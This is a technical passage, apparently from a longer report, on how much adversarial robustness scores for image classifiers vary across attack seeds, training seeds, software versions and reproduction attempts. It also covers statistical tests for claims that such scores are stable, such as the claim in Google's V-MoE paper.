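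For the 60% classifier, with one complete training run and the standard deviations above, the total variance is 0.49² + 0.8² + 0.3², so the standard error is 0.98 points. The 95% interval is ±1.9 points, twice as wide as the interval for the test set alone. Three complete runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points. These figures apply only if the spread between training runs is known. A team that estimates it from a few seeds needs a wider interval.

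### What no error bar covers

All of these calculations describe how much a score would vary if someone repeated the same procedure. They can't detect bias, an error that stays the same on every repetition. In robustness research, the main cause of bias is a weak attack.

In the running example, 4% of the images survive half of the attack runs. Averaging a hundred runs gives a very precise estimate of 60%, but an attacker needs to succeed only once. Counting an image as broken if any run succeeds lowers the score to 59% after two runs and to 58% after many. This removes the bias from unlucky starting points, but not the bias from images that this attack never breaks and a better one could.

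This second kind of bias can be enormous. Accuracy for the CIFAR-10 defence fell from 89.48% to zero under PGD with a different loss, yet with 10,000 images the 95% interval around the first score is only ±0.6 points. That interval correctly describes accuracy under the first attack but is useless as a measure of robustness.

Using the same attack on both models doesn't solve the problem either, because the attack may be weaker against one of them, as PGD may be against V-MoE. More seeds or test images would then narrow the error bar on the difference between their scores without correcting the bias.

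A score under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the upper end of its interval is more trustworthy than the lower end. For the 60% classifier, the interval is 59% to 61%. Apart from the small chance of an unusual test set, true robust accuracy is at most 61%, but it could be 50% or even zero.

The only remedy is to try other attacks. RobustBench lists a "best known" robust accuracy beside each AutoAttack score, and Croce and colleagues lower that figure when another attack does better. They also flag models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable and encourage attacks designed for those models. For the top CIFAR-10 entry at the time of their paper, a further attack lowered the score only from 66.58% to 66.56%, or two images in 10,000. Such a small drop gives some reassurance about the attack that an error bar could not have provided.

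## How much do robustness scores vary from run to run?

Repeating a strong attack on the same image classifier usually changes its robust accuracy by only hundredths of a percentage point. Retraining an adversarially trained classifier with a new seed typically changes it by a few tenths of a point. Models not trained to be robust can vary far more. In one experiment with ten seeds, the share of images proven robust was 83 points higher for the best seed than for the worst.

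### Repeating the attack

AutoAttack's results can vary between runs because it starts from random points and one of its components, Square Attack, searches at random. Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on each of four models. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.016 points for a CIFAR-10 model that averaged 62.82%, 0.018 for a CIFAR-100 model and 0.010 for an ImageNet model. A second CIFAR-10 model, attacked with a limit on the total change to the image, scored 78.80% every time.

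These differences amount to one or two images. With 10,000 test images, each image counts for 0.01 points, and about ten images on which the attack succeeds half the time would be enough to produce a standard deviation of 0.016. The ImageNet model was tested on 5,000 images, each counting for 0.02 points, so its four scores can have differed by only one image. AutoAttack probably varies so little because an image counts as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, and an unlucky start in one of them rarely changes the result.

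Adding another attack can affect the score more than changing the seed. RobustBench's leaderboard lists the first CIFAR-10 model at 62.76%, apparently because the model's creators combined AutoAttack with another attack. That is six images below the average of the four AutoAttack runs, or about four standard deviations.

RobustBench accepts only models whose outputs involve no randomness, so these figures don't apply to models that make random choices when they classify an image. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, built a CIFAR-10 classifier that adds random noise to each image. They tested the same trained model ten times on unaltered images. With one noise sample per image, its accuracy averaged 80.1% with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. When the model averaged its outputs over 16 samples, the standard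 deviation fell to 0.08 points and the accuracy rose to 80.9%. Anyone repeating such a test needs to know the number of samples, because it affects both the score and how much it varies between runs.

Software can also change a score. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch and torchvision, two standard programming libraries, changed the ImageNet accuracy of the same model by up to 0.16 points on unaltered images. That is eight images out of 5,000, far more than a new AutoAttack seed changes. They suspect the cause is small differences in how the libraries resize images, and they now specify which versions to use. They did not see this problem with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, whose images are already the right size for most models. They do not expect the library version to affect the ranking of defences.

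### Retraining with a new seed

In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with ordinary adversarial training and five times with their own method, ADR. ADR replaces each training label with a set of probabilities derived partly from a running average of the network's earlier versions. The team attacked all ten networks with 100 steps of PGD, using perturbations of up to 8/255.

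| Run | Ordinary adversarial training | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.80% | 55.13% |
| 2 | 52.28% | 54.88% |
| 3 | 52.74% | 54.92% |
| 4 | 52.55% | 54.91% |
| 5 | 52.63% | 54.73% |
| Average | 52.60% | 54.91% |

Wu and colleagues give the standard deviations as 0.18 and 0.13 points. Their formula divides by the number of runs, R, whereas the more usual R − 1 gives 0.20 and 0.14. Random variation in training can't explain ADR's 2.3-point lead, which is about 20 standard errors. Even the worst ADR run beat the best ordinary run by almost two points.

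The team also claims that ADR is more stable, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The variance of the ordinary runs is about twice that of the ADR runs. With only five runs of each, it would have to be nearly ten times that of the ADR runs for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

The choice of attack affects these scores far more than the seed does. Under AutoAttack, ordinary adversarial training scores 48.81% and ADR 50.38%, so ADR's lead shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.6. The choice of checkpoint, a version of the network saved during training, matters even more. These AutoAttack scores come from the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD. By the end of training, the ordinary network's score falls to 43.19%, because adversarially trained networks often lose robustness late in training. This 5.6-point drop is about 28 times the standard deviation between seeds. ADR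 loses less and finishes at 47.18%, which widens its lead to 4.0 points.

Patil and colleagues also measured the effect of the random seed. Their method, SNAP, adds noise to the images during adversarial training so that the network resists several types of perturbation. They trained two versions four times each, one based on PGD and the other on FreeAdv, a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. Against a PGD attack with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the standard deviations of the robustness scores were 0.61 and 0.74 points, respectively. When the network also had to classify each image correctly under two other types of attack, they were 0.29 and 0.83.

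Those figures are about three times as large as Wu and colleagues', but the difference may arise because Patil and colleagues attacked only the first 1,000 test images, while Wu and colleagues used 10,000. If a new seed changes the result on each image independently, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. Wu and colleagues' 0.20 points would then become about 0.6 on 1,000 images, close to what Patil and colleagues found. The two methods may therefore be about equally stable.

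Most of the gains that Patil and colleagues report are much larger than this variation. Adding SNAP to PGD training raised accuracy against all three types of attack from 15.7% to 33.5%. Smaller gaps are less certain. In their main results, SNAP scored 30.8% with FastAdv, another low-compute form of training, and 29.6% with FreeAdv. But the four FreeAdv runs averaged 30.4%, so most of that 1.2-point gap could be due to chance.

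### Does a lucky seed stay lucky?

Researchers have studied the effect of seeds more thoroughly for ordinary accuracy, measured without an attacker. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) Is All You Need*, Picard (2021) tried 50 seeds on ImageNet. According to Le and Cao's (2026) summary in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, the standard deviation was 0.1 points and the gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.5. Picard found this worrying because researchers often treat a half-point improvement on ImageNet as significant. The gap is about what one should expect, since 50 normally distributed values span 4.5 standard deviations on average. Picard started from pre-trained networks, so his figures don't include any variation from pre-training.

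Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, argues that much of this variation would not carry over to new data. He found that networks trained with different seeds on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet make roughly independent errors on the test images. Le and Cao report a correlation of only 3.1% between a seed's performance on one set of test data and its performance on another. A seed that does better than others on one test set is therefore hardly more likely to do better on the next, and the networks would be almost equally accurate on unlimited new images.

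Jordan's result suggests a check on robustness scores. If a new seed changes the result on each image independently, the standard deviation across seeds can't exceed the standard error for a finite test set, √( p · (1 − p) / n ), where p is the robust accuracy and n is the number of test images. A standard deviation well above this limit means that the seed changes the results on many images together.

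The observed figure is 0.20 points for Wu and colleagues' ordinary networks, below the limit of 0.50, and 0.61 points for Patil and colleagues' PGD version, below the limit of about 1.6. Both results are consistent with Jordan's explanation but don't prove it. Proving it would require each network's results on each image, or scores on two separate test sets.

### Ten seeds and a range of 83 points

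Le and Cao measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the model's answer. They used α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verifier competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It calculates bounds on the network's output over all permitted versions of an image. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the answer can change, it divides the problem into smaller cases and calculates bounds for each.

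The networks were ResNets with only four layers. Le and Cao trained ten on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ten to recognise frost in a NASA collection of Mars photographs. They reduced the Mars photographs to the MNIST format of 28 by 28 grey pixels. For each network, they gave the verifier 100 test images and up to five minutes per image. They also split the images in half and calculated the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves.

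| Dataset | Budget | Average certified | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.42 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.46 |
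| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.58 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

If the results on 100 images varied independently from run to run, the standard deviation of the score would be at most 5 points. The MNIST standard deviations are four to six times that, and the correlations between halves are close to 1. Some of these networks are therefore much easier to certify than others, and a seed that gives a high score on one set of images also gives a high score on new images. Jordan found the opposite for ordinary accuracy.

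The Mars results are less clear. At five of the six budgets, the standard deviation is only slightly above the limit. Le and Cao treat the weak correlations as a problem, because the best seed on one half may not be the best on the other. But weak correlations also suggest that much of the variation is specific to the test images, which is Jordan's harmless case. The correlations are also imprecise. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79.

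Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that the improvements are unconvincing because seed variation is larger. They are right to ask for intervals, but their experiment doesn't show how much the results in those 11 papers would vary.

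One reason is that they trained their networks with the ordinary classification loss and no robustness method, whereas the 11 papers are about such methods. The budgets are also very small. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for a budget of 0.3, more than 40 times 0.007. If the Mars budgets are on the same 0-to-1 scale, they are all less than a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. For Mars, the comparison also relies on the standard deviation of 11.8 points at the largest budget. The standard deviations at the other five budgets are smaller than the improvements in five of the 11 papers.

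The score also depends on the verifier's time limit. An image can fail because the network is not robust on it or because five minutes is too short for a proof, so some of the variation may come from how hard the networks are to analyse. Results can also depend on the hardware. Le and Cao note that the organisers of the 2025 competition got different results from the same verification on different machines because of rounding errors.

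Le and Cao emphasise that the MNIST networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, about 500 times smaller than the 28.9 points for certified robustness. The contrast is partly due to their stopping training once each network reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, which kept the accuracies close together. Networks with different seeds may therefore have trained for different lengths of time, which could have added to the variation in certified robustness.

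The 83-point range is still real for these networks. Even allowing for the small number of seeds, the true standard deviation at a budget of 0.007 is probably at least 20 points. Networks with almost the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in robustness when they aren't trained for it.

### Language models and their graders

The robustness of fine-tuned language models can also vary widely from run to run. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (ICML 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, fine-tuned models of many sizes to classify text, using three seeds for each size. The attack success rate differed widely between seeds, and the median of the three did not improve steadily as the models grew.

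Three seeds are too few to tell whether the uneven trend is real. For normally distributed scores, the median of three runs has a standard error of about 0.67 standard deviations. If the standard deviation between seeds were 10 points, the medians would vary by about 7 points even if robustness improved smoothly with size.

For models that write free text, changing the grader can also change the score. If a share a of attacks really succeed, the grader reports

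reported success rate = t · a + f · (1 − a)

where t is the share of successful attacks that it recognises and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the true rate is 20%. A lenient grader with t = 95% and f = 10% reports 27%. A strict grader with t = 75% and f = 2% reports about 17%. Both agree with the truth on more than 90% of the answers, yet their scores differ by ten points.

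### The measurements side by side

The scores in this table are robust or certified accuracy unless the row says otherwise.

| Source | Model and data | Attack or verifier | What changed between runs | Runs | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Attack seed | 4 | 62.82% | 0.016 |
| Croce and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, limit of 0.5 on total change | Attack seed | 4 | 78.80% | 0.000 |
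| Croce and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Attack seed | 4 | 28.84% | 0.018 |
| Croce and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Attack seed | 4 | 25.31% | 0.010 |
| Patil and colleagues | ResNet-18 with one noise sample, CIFAR-10 | None (unaltered images) | Noise in the model | 10 | 80.1% | 0.22 |
| Picard | ResNet-50, ImageNet | None (unaltered images) | Training seed, after pre-training | 50 | – | 0.1 |
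| Wu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | PGD, 100 steps, 8/255 | Training seed | 5 | 52.60% | 0.20 |
| Wu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ADR | PGD, 100 steps, 8/255 | Training seed | 5 | 54.91% | 0.14 |
| Patil and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, SNAP with PGD | PGD, 100 steps, 0.031 | Training seed | 4 | 43.1% | 0.61 |
| Patil and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, SNAP with FreeAdv | PGD, 100 steps, 0.031 | Training seed | 4 | 39.2% | 0.74 |
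| Le and Cao | Four-layer ResNet, Mars frost | α,β-CROWN, 0.0006 | Training seed | 10 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Le and Cao | Four-layer ResNet, MNIST | α,β-CROWN, 0.007 | Training seed | 10 | 54.3% | 28.9 |

### Why some scores are stable and others are not

No study in the table tests why the variation differs so much, so any explanation is an inference. Part of the reason is probably how much the score falls when the budget grows by a given percentage. On MNIST, the average certified share drops from 81.6% to 22.3% between budgets of 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. At that rate, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the perturbation a network can withstand, which is 14% of the budget. The Mars scores fall by about 64 points for every 0.001, but the Mars budgets are so small that a 10% increase lowers the score by only about 4 points,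 compared with about 21 on MNIST. The standard deviation of 5.9 points at a Mars budget of 0.0006 therefore corresponds to about 15% of the budget, so by this measure the Mars networks vary about as much as the MNIST ones, even though their scores look much steadier.

Steepness can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues' standard adversarially trained networks fall from 82.4% accuracy on unaltered images to 52.6% at 8/255, or about 3.7 points for each step of 1/255. Their standard deviation of 0.20 points therefore corresponds to less than 1% of the budget. This comparison is rough because one figure comes from an attack and the other from a verifier, on different kinds of network. But the gap between 14% and less than 1% is large enough to suggest that adversarial training makes robustness more consistent. It penalises every network for errors at the same budget, whereas ordinary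 training doesn't target robustness at all. FAR.AI's results fit this pattern if, as seems likely, the models that varied widely were the ones without adversarial training.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee stability, however, because it can fail completely. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attacks that may change up to 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by any amount. A network trained on a quick one-step version of the attack correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack. It had learned to recognise that attack without becoming robust. Under a stronger set of attacks, its accuracy was 0.0%, compared with 36.2% for a network trained with 20 steps.

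The failed networks' accuracy on unaltered images also fluctuated sharply during training. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to an uneven training loss, where a small change in the parameters can change the loss a lot. Smoothing the loss and adding noise to the training images raised the accuracy of one-step training under the strong attacks to 63.0%. They also report standard deviations for their results, but a method close to the point of failure might succeed with most seeds and fail with others, and a few runs could easily miss those failures.

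These measurements suggest that a new fine-tuning seed would probably change the results in Google's mixture-of-experts paper less for the adversarially fine-tuned models than for the ordinary ones. They can't be used to estimate the effect of a new pre-training seed, because none of these experiments repeated a large pre-training run.

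## Do robustness results reproduce when data and code are public?

Robustness results often reproduce when the data and code are public, but a team that writes its own training code can miss the published score by several points. On CIFAR-10, a public dataset, independent teams have come within a fraction of a point of a published score, beaten it, or fallen almost four points short. Papers often omit training settings that can cause gaps of that size.

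### A score that came out 3.66 points lower

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) generated a million extra training images with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. The model had been trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An ordinary classifier with 95.68% accuracy labelled the new images. The team then adversarially trained a WideResNet-70-16, a 70-layer network with 267 million parameters, on a mixture of original and generated images. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 63.58%, compared with 57.14% for the same architecture trained without the generated images.

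The training used a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimises

L( f(x), y ) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises the network if an attack can change its output probabilities, whether or not the original answer was right. KL measures the difference between the probabilities with and without the attack, and β sets the balance between the terms.

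DeepMind released its training code and the million images. Debenedetti and colleagues used those images in their study of 320 CIFAR-10 models, and one of their setups was meant to match DeepMind's. They wrote their own training code, building on a standard library of image models and following the published papers and code. Their model had the same architecture, loss, and number of attack steps and training rounds as DeepMind's, and it scored 59.92% under AutoAttack. They rechecked their code and settings but could not match DeepMind's result.

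Gowal and colleagues ran both AutoAttack and a mixture of its two PGD attacks and another attack, and published the lower result, 63.58%. AutoAttack alone gave 63.62%, so the like-for-like gap is 3.70 points.

Chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large. If both teams scored all 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference is at most about

√( 0.6358 × 0.3642 / 10,000 + 0.5992 × 0.4008 / 10,000 ) = 0.69 points

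which makes the gap more than five standard errors. The true standard error is probably smaller, because both models faced the same images.

A lucky random seed is also unlikely to explain the gap. Gowal and colleagues trained ten copies of a smaller network without generated images, and their robust accuracy averaged 54.44%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. If the large network varies as much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.55 points, less than a sixth of the gap. The DeepMind team also trained two models for each setting and kept the better one, but this would raise the score by only about 0.2 points on average.

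The results for the other models in the study suggest a cause that affected all of them. The best of the 320 models scored 60.14%, less than the 60.73% that Gowal and colleagues got from a WideResNet-28-10 with about a seventh of the parameters. If only one training run had gone badly, similar models in the study should have scored higher.

### What differed between the two recipes

Comparing the two papers turns up several differences and omissions:

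| Setting | Gowal and colleagues | Debenedetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | SiLU | GELU |
| Attack during training | 10 steps with the Adam optimiser, step size 0.1 | 10 steps of PGD, step size not given |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | Not given |
| Batch size and initial learning rate | 1,024 and 0.4 | Not given |
| Images used to choose the checkpoint | 1,024 separate validation images | Part of the test set |

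Debenedetti and colleagues mistakenly list GELU as part of DeepMind's recipe. SiLU and GELU are similar smooth functions, so this alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall. Choosing the checkpoint on test images would tend to raise their score, so it can't explain the shortfall either. The settings they don't report are more plausible causes.

Running DeepMind's own code on the released images would be the best way to find out, but Debenedetti and colleagues don't report doing so. A score near 63.6% would mean the problem lay in the new code, while a score near 60% would mean the published result depended on something DeepMind had not released. Without this test, their suggestion that the original methods may rely on "relatively brittle features" is only one possible explanation.

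The gap also weakens their main conclusion, that more compute does little for robustness. They fitted the formula

accuracy = C · (compute)^α

to their best models and found α = 0.01. By that formula, raising a score from 59.92% to 63.58% would take nearly 400 times as much compute. The exact multiple is very uncertain because α is rounded, but DeepMind reached the higher score with the same architecture and the same number of training rounds. The formula may therefore describe the limits of this training code better than the limits of adversarial training.

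### Small settings with large effects

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, noticed that two well-known implementations of adversarial training differed in minor settings, and found that these settings could change robust accuracy by about five points. They then compared the settings of 21 published methods. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every update, was 0.0001 in four, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

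The table shows how much such choices can matter on CIFAR-10. The last row comes from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), and the others come from Pang and colleagues.

| Change | Attack | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | AutoAttack | 52.2% | 46.4% |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128, same learning rate | PGD | 56.6% | 50.2% |
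| Batches of 512 instead of 128, learning rate scaled to match | PGD | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Adam instead of SGD for updating the parameters | AutoAttack | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| GELU instead of ReLU as the activation function | PGD | 53.6% | 52.2% |
| Stored instead of current batch statistics during attacks | AutoAttack | 52.2% | 51.9% |
| Last checkpoints instead of the best one | PGD | 56.8% | 48.6% |

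Accuracy on unaltered images is a poor indicator of these problems. The changes to weight decay and batch size in the first two rows moved it by only 0.2 points. A team could closely match a paper's accuracy on unaltered images, conclude that its own code was correct, and still end up with a much less robust model.

The row on batch statistics concerns batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance. While generating attacks during training, the network can calculate these from the current batch or use stored averages. Across six architectures, the choice changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points in either direction. Pang and colleagues give one score per setting without error bars, so differences this small could be due to the random seed, though the effects of weight decay and batch size are far too large for the seed to explain.

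Rice and colleagues found that robustness on CIFAR-10 peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined, even as the network kept improving on its training images. On ImageNet, robustness had fallen 22.8 points from its peak by the end of training. They also found that early stopping, which means using a checkpoint from before the end of training, gave plain adversarial training about the same robustness as almost all the newer methods they considered. Many published improvements may therefore have come partly from when the teams stopped training.

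Weight averaging, which tests a running average of the network's recent parameters instead of the final ones, has a smaller effect. Gowal and colleagues describe this effect as comparable to a 0.93-point gain they measured in another experiment.

Of these settings, weight decay and batch size are the most likely to explain the 3.66-point gap. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the network and the other settings. However, those networks were trained without generated images, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that the choice of loss and weight averaging mattered less once they added them. The same could be true of weight decay. Early stopping and weight averaging are unlikely explanations, since both teams used them.

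### Teams that matched or beat published scores

Other teams have come much closer to published results. Rice and colleagues reran TRADES and got a robust accuracy of 55.9%, against a reported 56.6%, a difference of about one standard error. Both figures come from the checkpoint that did best on the test set, so both are slightly too high. At the end of training, the rerun's accuracy was 49.4%. Anyone who repeated the experiment without knowing when to stop training would have ended up seven points below the reported figure and might have concluded that TRADES did not work.

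*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which is not by the team behind AdvXL, lists two results that come close to a counterexample to the failed attempt. One is from a 2022 method by Pang and a different group of co-authors, listed at 63.74% with the same architecture as DeepMind's model, a million generated images and 400 rounds of training. This was a new method, not an exact repeat, but it shows that a team outside DeepMind could reach the same level of robustness with similar resources.

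Wang and colleagues' own model with the same architecture did better still, at 65.54%. They used a newer diffusion model to generate the million images, so better data probably explains part of the two-point gain over DeepMind. They based their training code on Rahul Rade's *Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an unofficial rewrite of DeepMind's training code for the PyTorch library. Debenedetti and colleagues consulted the same rewrite but wrote their own code. If Rade's code had the same weakness as Debenedetti and colleagues' code, the newer images would have had to add about 5.6 points to reach 65.54%. That is possible, but it seems more likely that Rade's code trains models about as well as DeepMind's.

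Wang and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-28-10 five times and got 63.35%, with a spread of 0.12 points. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a similar 63.03% for TRADES with the same architecture and image generator, but it used 20 million generated images instead of one million, so it is not an exact repeat either. The difference of 0.32 points is small, but it is more than twice either reported spread (the second paper's was 0.13 points), so differences in the training setup may have contributed to it, along with chance.

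These successes don't show how often reproductions fail, because teams that can't match a published score may drop the attempt without reporting it, whereas they can publish an improvement. Debenedetti and colleagues were unusual in reporting their failure, which they could do because their study had a different main purpose.

### Shared tools standardise the scoring

Shared software has made scoring more consistent than training. Debenedetti and colleagues note that most robustness libraries mainly evaluate models, though a few also implement defences. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench fixes the attack and the budget but lets each team choose how to train. Two laboratories can therefore agree on a finished model's score to within a few hundredths of a point, yet get very different scores when they train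 the model themselves.

A shared training program could narrow that difference. Rade's rewrite already does this to some extent, because later teams can change one part of a working recipe and leave the rest unchanged. But if many teams use the same code, their results can agree because they share the same mistake. An independent rewrite like the one by Debenedetti and colleagues is a harder test, and a failure is more informative if the team can compare its code with the original step by step.

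### What the weights, code and data contributed

Results agreed most closely when model weights were public. DeepMind's release notes list three models from the 2021 paper, all trained on 100 million generated images. The best scores 66.11% under AutoAttack in DeepMind's own tests, and Wang and colleagues quote the same figure from RobustBench. The model that scored 63.58% is not listed. If its weights had been public, Debenedetti and colleagues could have tested it with their own tools to rule out differences in testing, then compared its settings and behaviour with those of their model.

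For DeepMind's 63.58% model, the notes provide the training images but not the weights. For its 66.11% model, they provide the weights but only one million of the 100 million generated images, so an outsider would have to generate the rest. Even a fairly generous release can therefore leave outsiders able to test a model but not retrain it exactly, or to retrain it but not compare it with the original.

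Public code shows details that a written description omits or gets wrong, such as the activation function. Running it also allows an exact repeat of the experiment. Rewriting the code from a description tests whether the method still works after small changes, which is useful but makes a failure harder to interpret.

Missing **data** can affect results less than a wrong setting. Rade tells users to expect robust accuracy about 0.5 points below that of *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), an earlier DeepMind paper, because that paper's set of extra labelled images is not public. Users can substitute a similar set that another team released. The loss would probably be larger without a close substitute, and JFT-300M has none.

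Releasing JFT-300M would therefore solve only part of the problem with Google's mixture-of-experts paper. Outsiders could repeat the pre-training, but if their V-MoE turned out less robust, they would not know whether Google's run had been lucky or their own settings were wrong. The fine-tuning batch size in the paper differs from the one in its public code by a factor of four. On CIFAR-10, a change of that size without adjusting the learning rate lowered the score by more than six points. To interpret a shortfall, outsiders would also need Google's exact settings and its trained models.

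## How should a claim that a metric is stable be judged?

Readers can test a claim that a metric is stable only if they know what varied between measurements, how many models were trained separately, and how large a difference still counts as stable. Google's mixture-of-experts paper gives none of these. Its figures and a related Google study suggest that V-MoE's lead on unaltered images is too large to be due to chance, but nobody has measured how much chance could affect its lead under attack.

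### Four questions to ask

1. **Stable over what?** Scores can be stable over attack seeds but not over training seeds, model sizes or datasets.
2. **How many independent trainings?** Testing one trained model a hundred times reveals nothing about the next model from the same recipe.
3. **Within what margin?** "Stable to within 0.3 points" is a claim that someone can check, while "fairly stable" is not.
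4. **Is that margin small compared with the claimed effect?** A spread of 0.5 points hardly matters for a ten-point gain but could account for all of a one-point gain.

The answer to the first question can change the verdict. *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) reports each result over several seeds for V-MoE and ViT models of several sizes, pre-trained on JFT-300M and fine-tuned on ImageNet. It shares three authors with the mixture-of-experts robustness paper. The standard deviations below are calculated from its standard errors.

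The largest V-MoE, H/14, had a standard deviation in error of about 0.3 points on ordinary ImageNet images, but between 2.2 and 2.5 points on the harder photographs of ImageNet-A. The much smaller V-MoE-B/32 varied by only 0.3 points on ImageNet-A. Someone who had checked only ordinary images, or only the smaller model, would have wrongly concluded that the metric was stable for the larger model on harder images.

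### Finding no difference is not the same as showing there is none

Suppose one training method is one point more robust than another, and scores from each have a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds. A team that trains three models with each method and runs an ordinary t-test has only about a 35% chance of finding a significant difference, so small experiments can make methods look alike when they differ.

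An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The scores count as equivalent only if the data rule this out in both directions:

|d| + t · SE < Δ

Here d is the observed difference, SE is its standard error, and t is the value that cuts off the top 5% of Student's t distribution. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. With few runs or noisy scores, the interval is wide and the test fails, so a team can't demonstrate stability by collecting too little data.

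Two comparisons from Allingham and colleagues' results show how the two kinds of test differ. The margin of 0.25 points is illustrative.

| Comparison on ImageNet | Difference in accuracy | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.25 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE-B/32 with four experts per token or two, 8 runs each | 0.06 points | −0.05 to 0.17 | No | Yes |
| V-MoE-H/14 or ViT-H/14, 4 runs each | 0.10 points | −0.20 to 0.40 | No | No |

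An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either row. But the data in the second row are compatible with a lead of 0.4 points for V-MoE, so they don't show that the two models are equally accurate.

A claim that one method gives consistent scores needs a similar test of the standard deviation. The upper 95% limit on the true standard deviation has to be below the margin. That limit is 4.4 times the observed standard deviation with three runs, 2.4 times with five, and 1.6 times with ten. Showing that the true standard deviation is below 0.5 points therefore requires an observed value of 0.11 or less with three runs, but 0.30 is low enough with ten. Wu and colleagues' five ordinary adversarially trained networks had an observed standard deviation of 0.20, which just passes.

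### What "different settings" covers

Puigcerver and colleagues left out error bars because of "fairly stable adversarial accuracy metrics across different settings". They probably meant that V-MoE stayed ahead of ViT-B/32 across those settings, since accuracy itself changed with the attack budget. Even a small budget raised ViT-B/32's false discovery rate on JFT by about 14 points.

Most of the settings in the paper involve no new pre-training:

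| What changed | New training | Can agreement show that training noise is small? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack budget | None | No |
| PGD or AutoPGD | None | No |
| Ordinary or adversarial fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only | Slightly, for fine-tuning noise |
| Number of experts | Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes, to some extent |

Every point on a curve of error against budget comes from the same trained model, so the curves provide less evidence than the number of points suggests. If V-MoE's pre-training went unusually well by chance, it could be ahead at every budget and under both attacks. Agreement between PGD and AutoPGD does make it less likely that V-MoE's lead comes from a weakness in one attack.

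The models with different numbers of experts give the team's reason its best support. Each had its own pre-training and fine-tuning, so each had its own luck. If luck mattered a lot, their scores should be scattered, unless it happened to cancel out the effect of the extra experts. The paper lists their scores on unaltered images:

| Experts | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate on JFT-300M | 59.5% | 58.6% | 57.3% | 56.4% | 56.5% |
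| ImageNet error | 18.9% | 18.7% | 18.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

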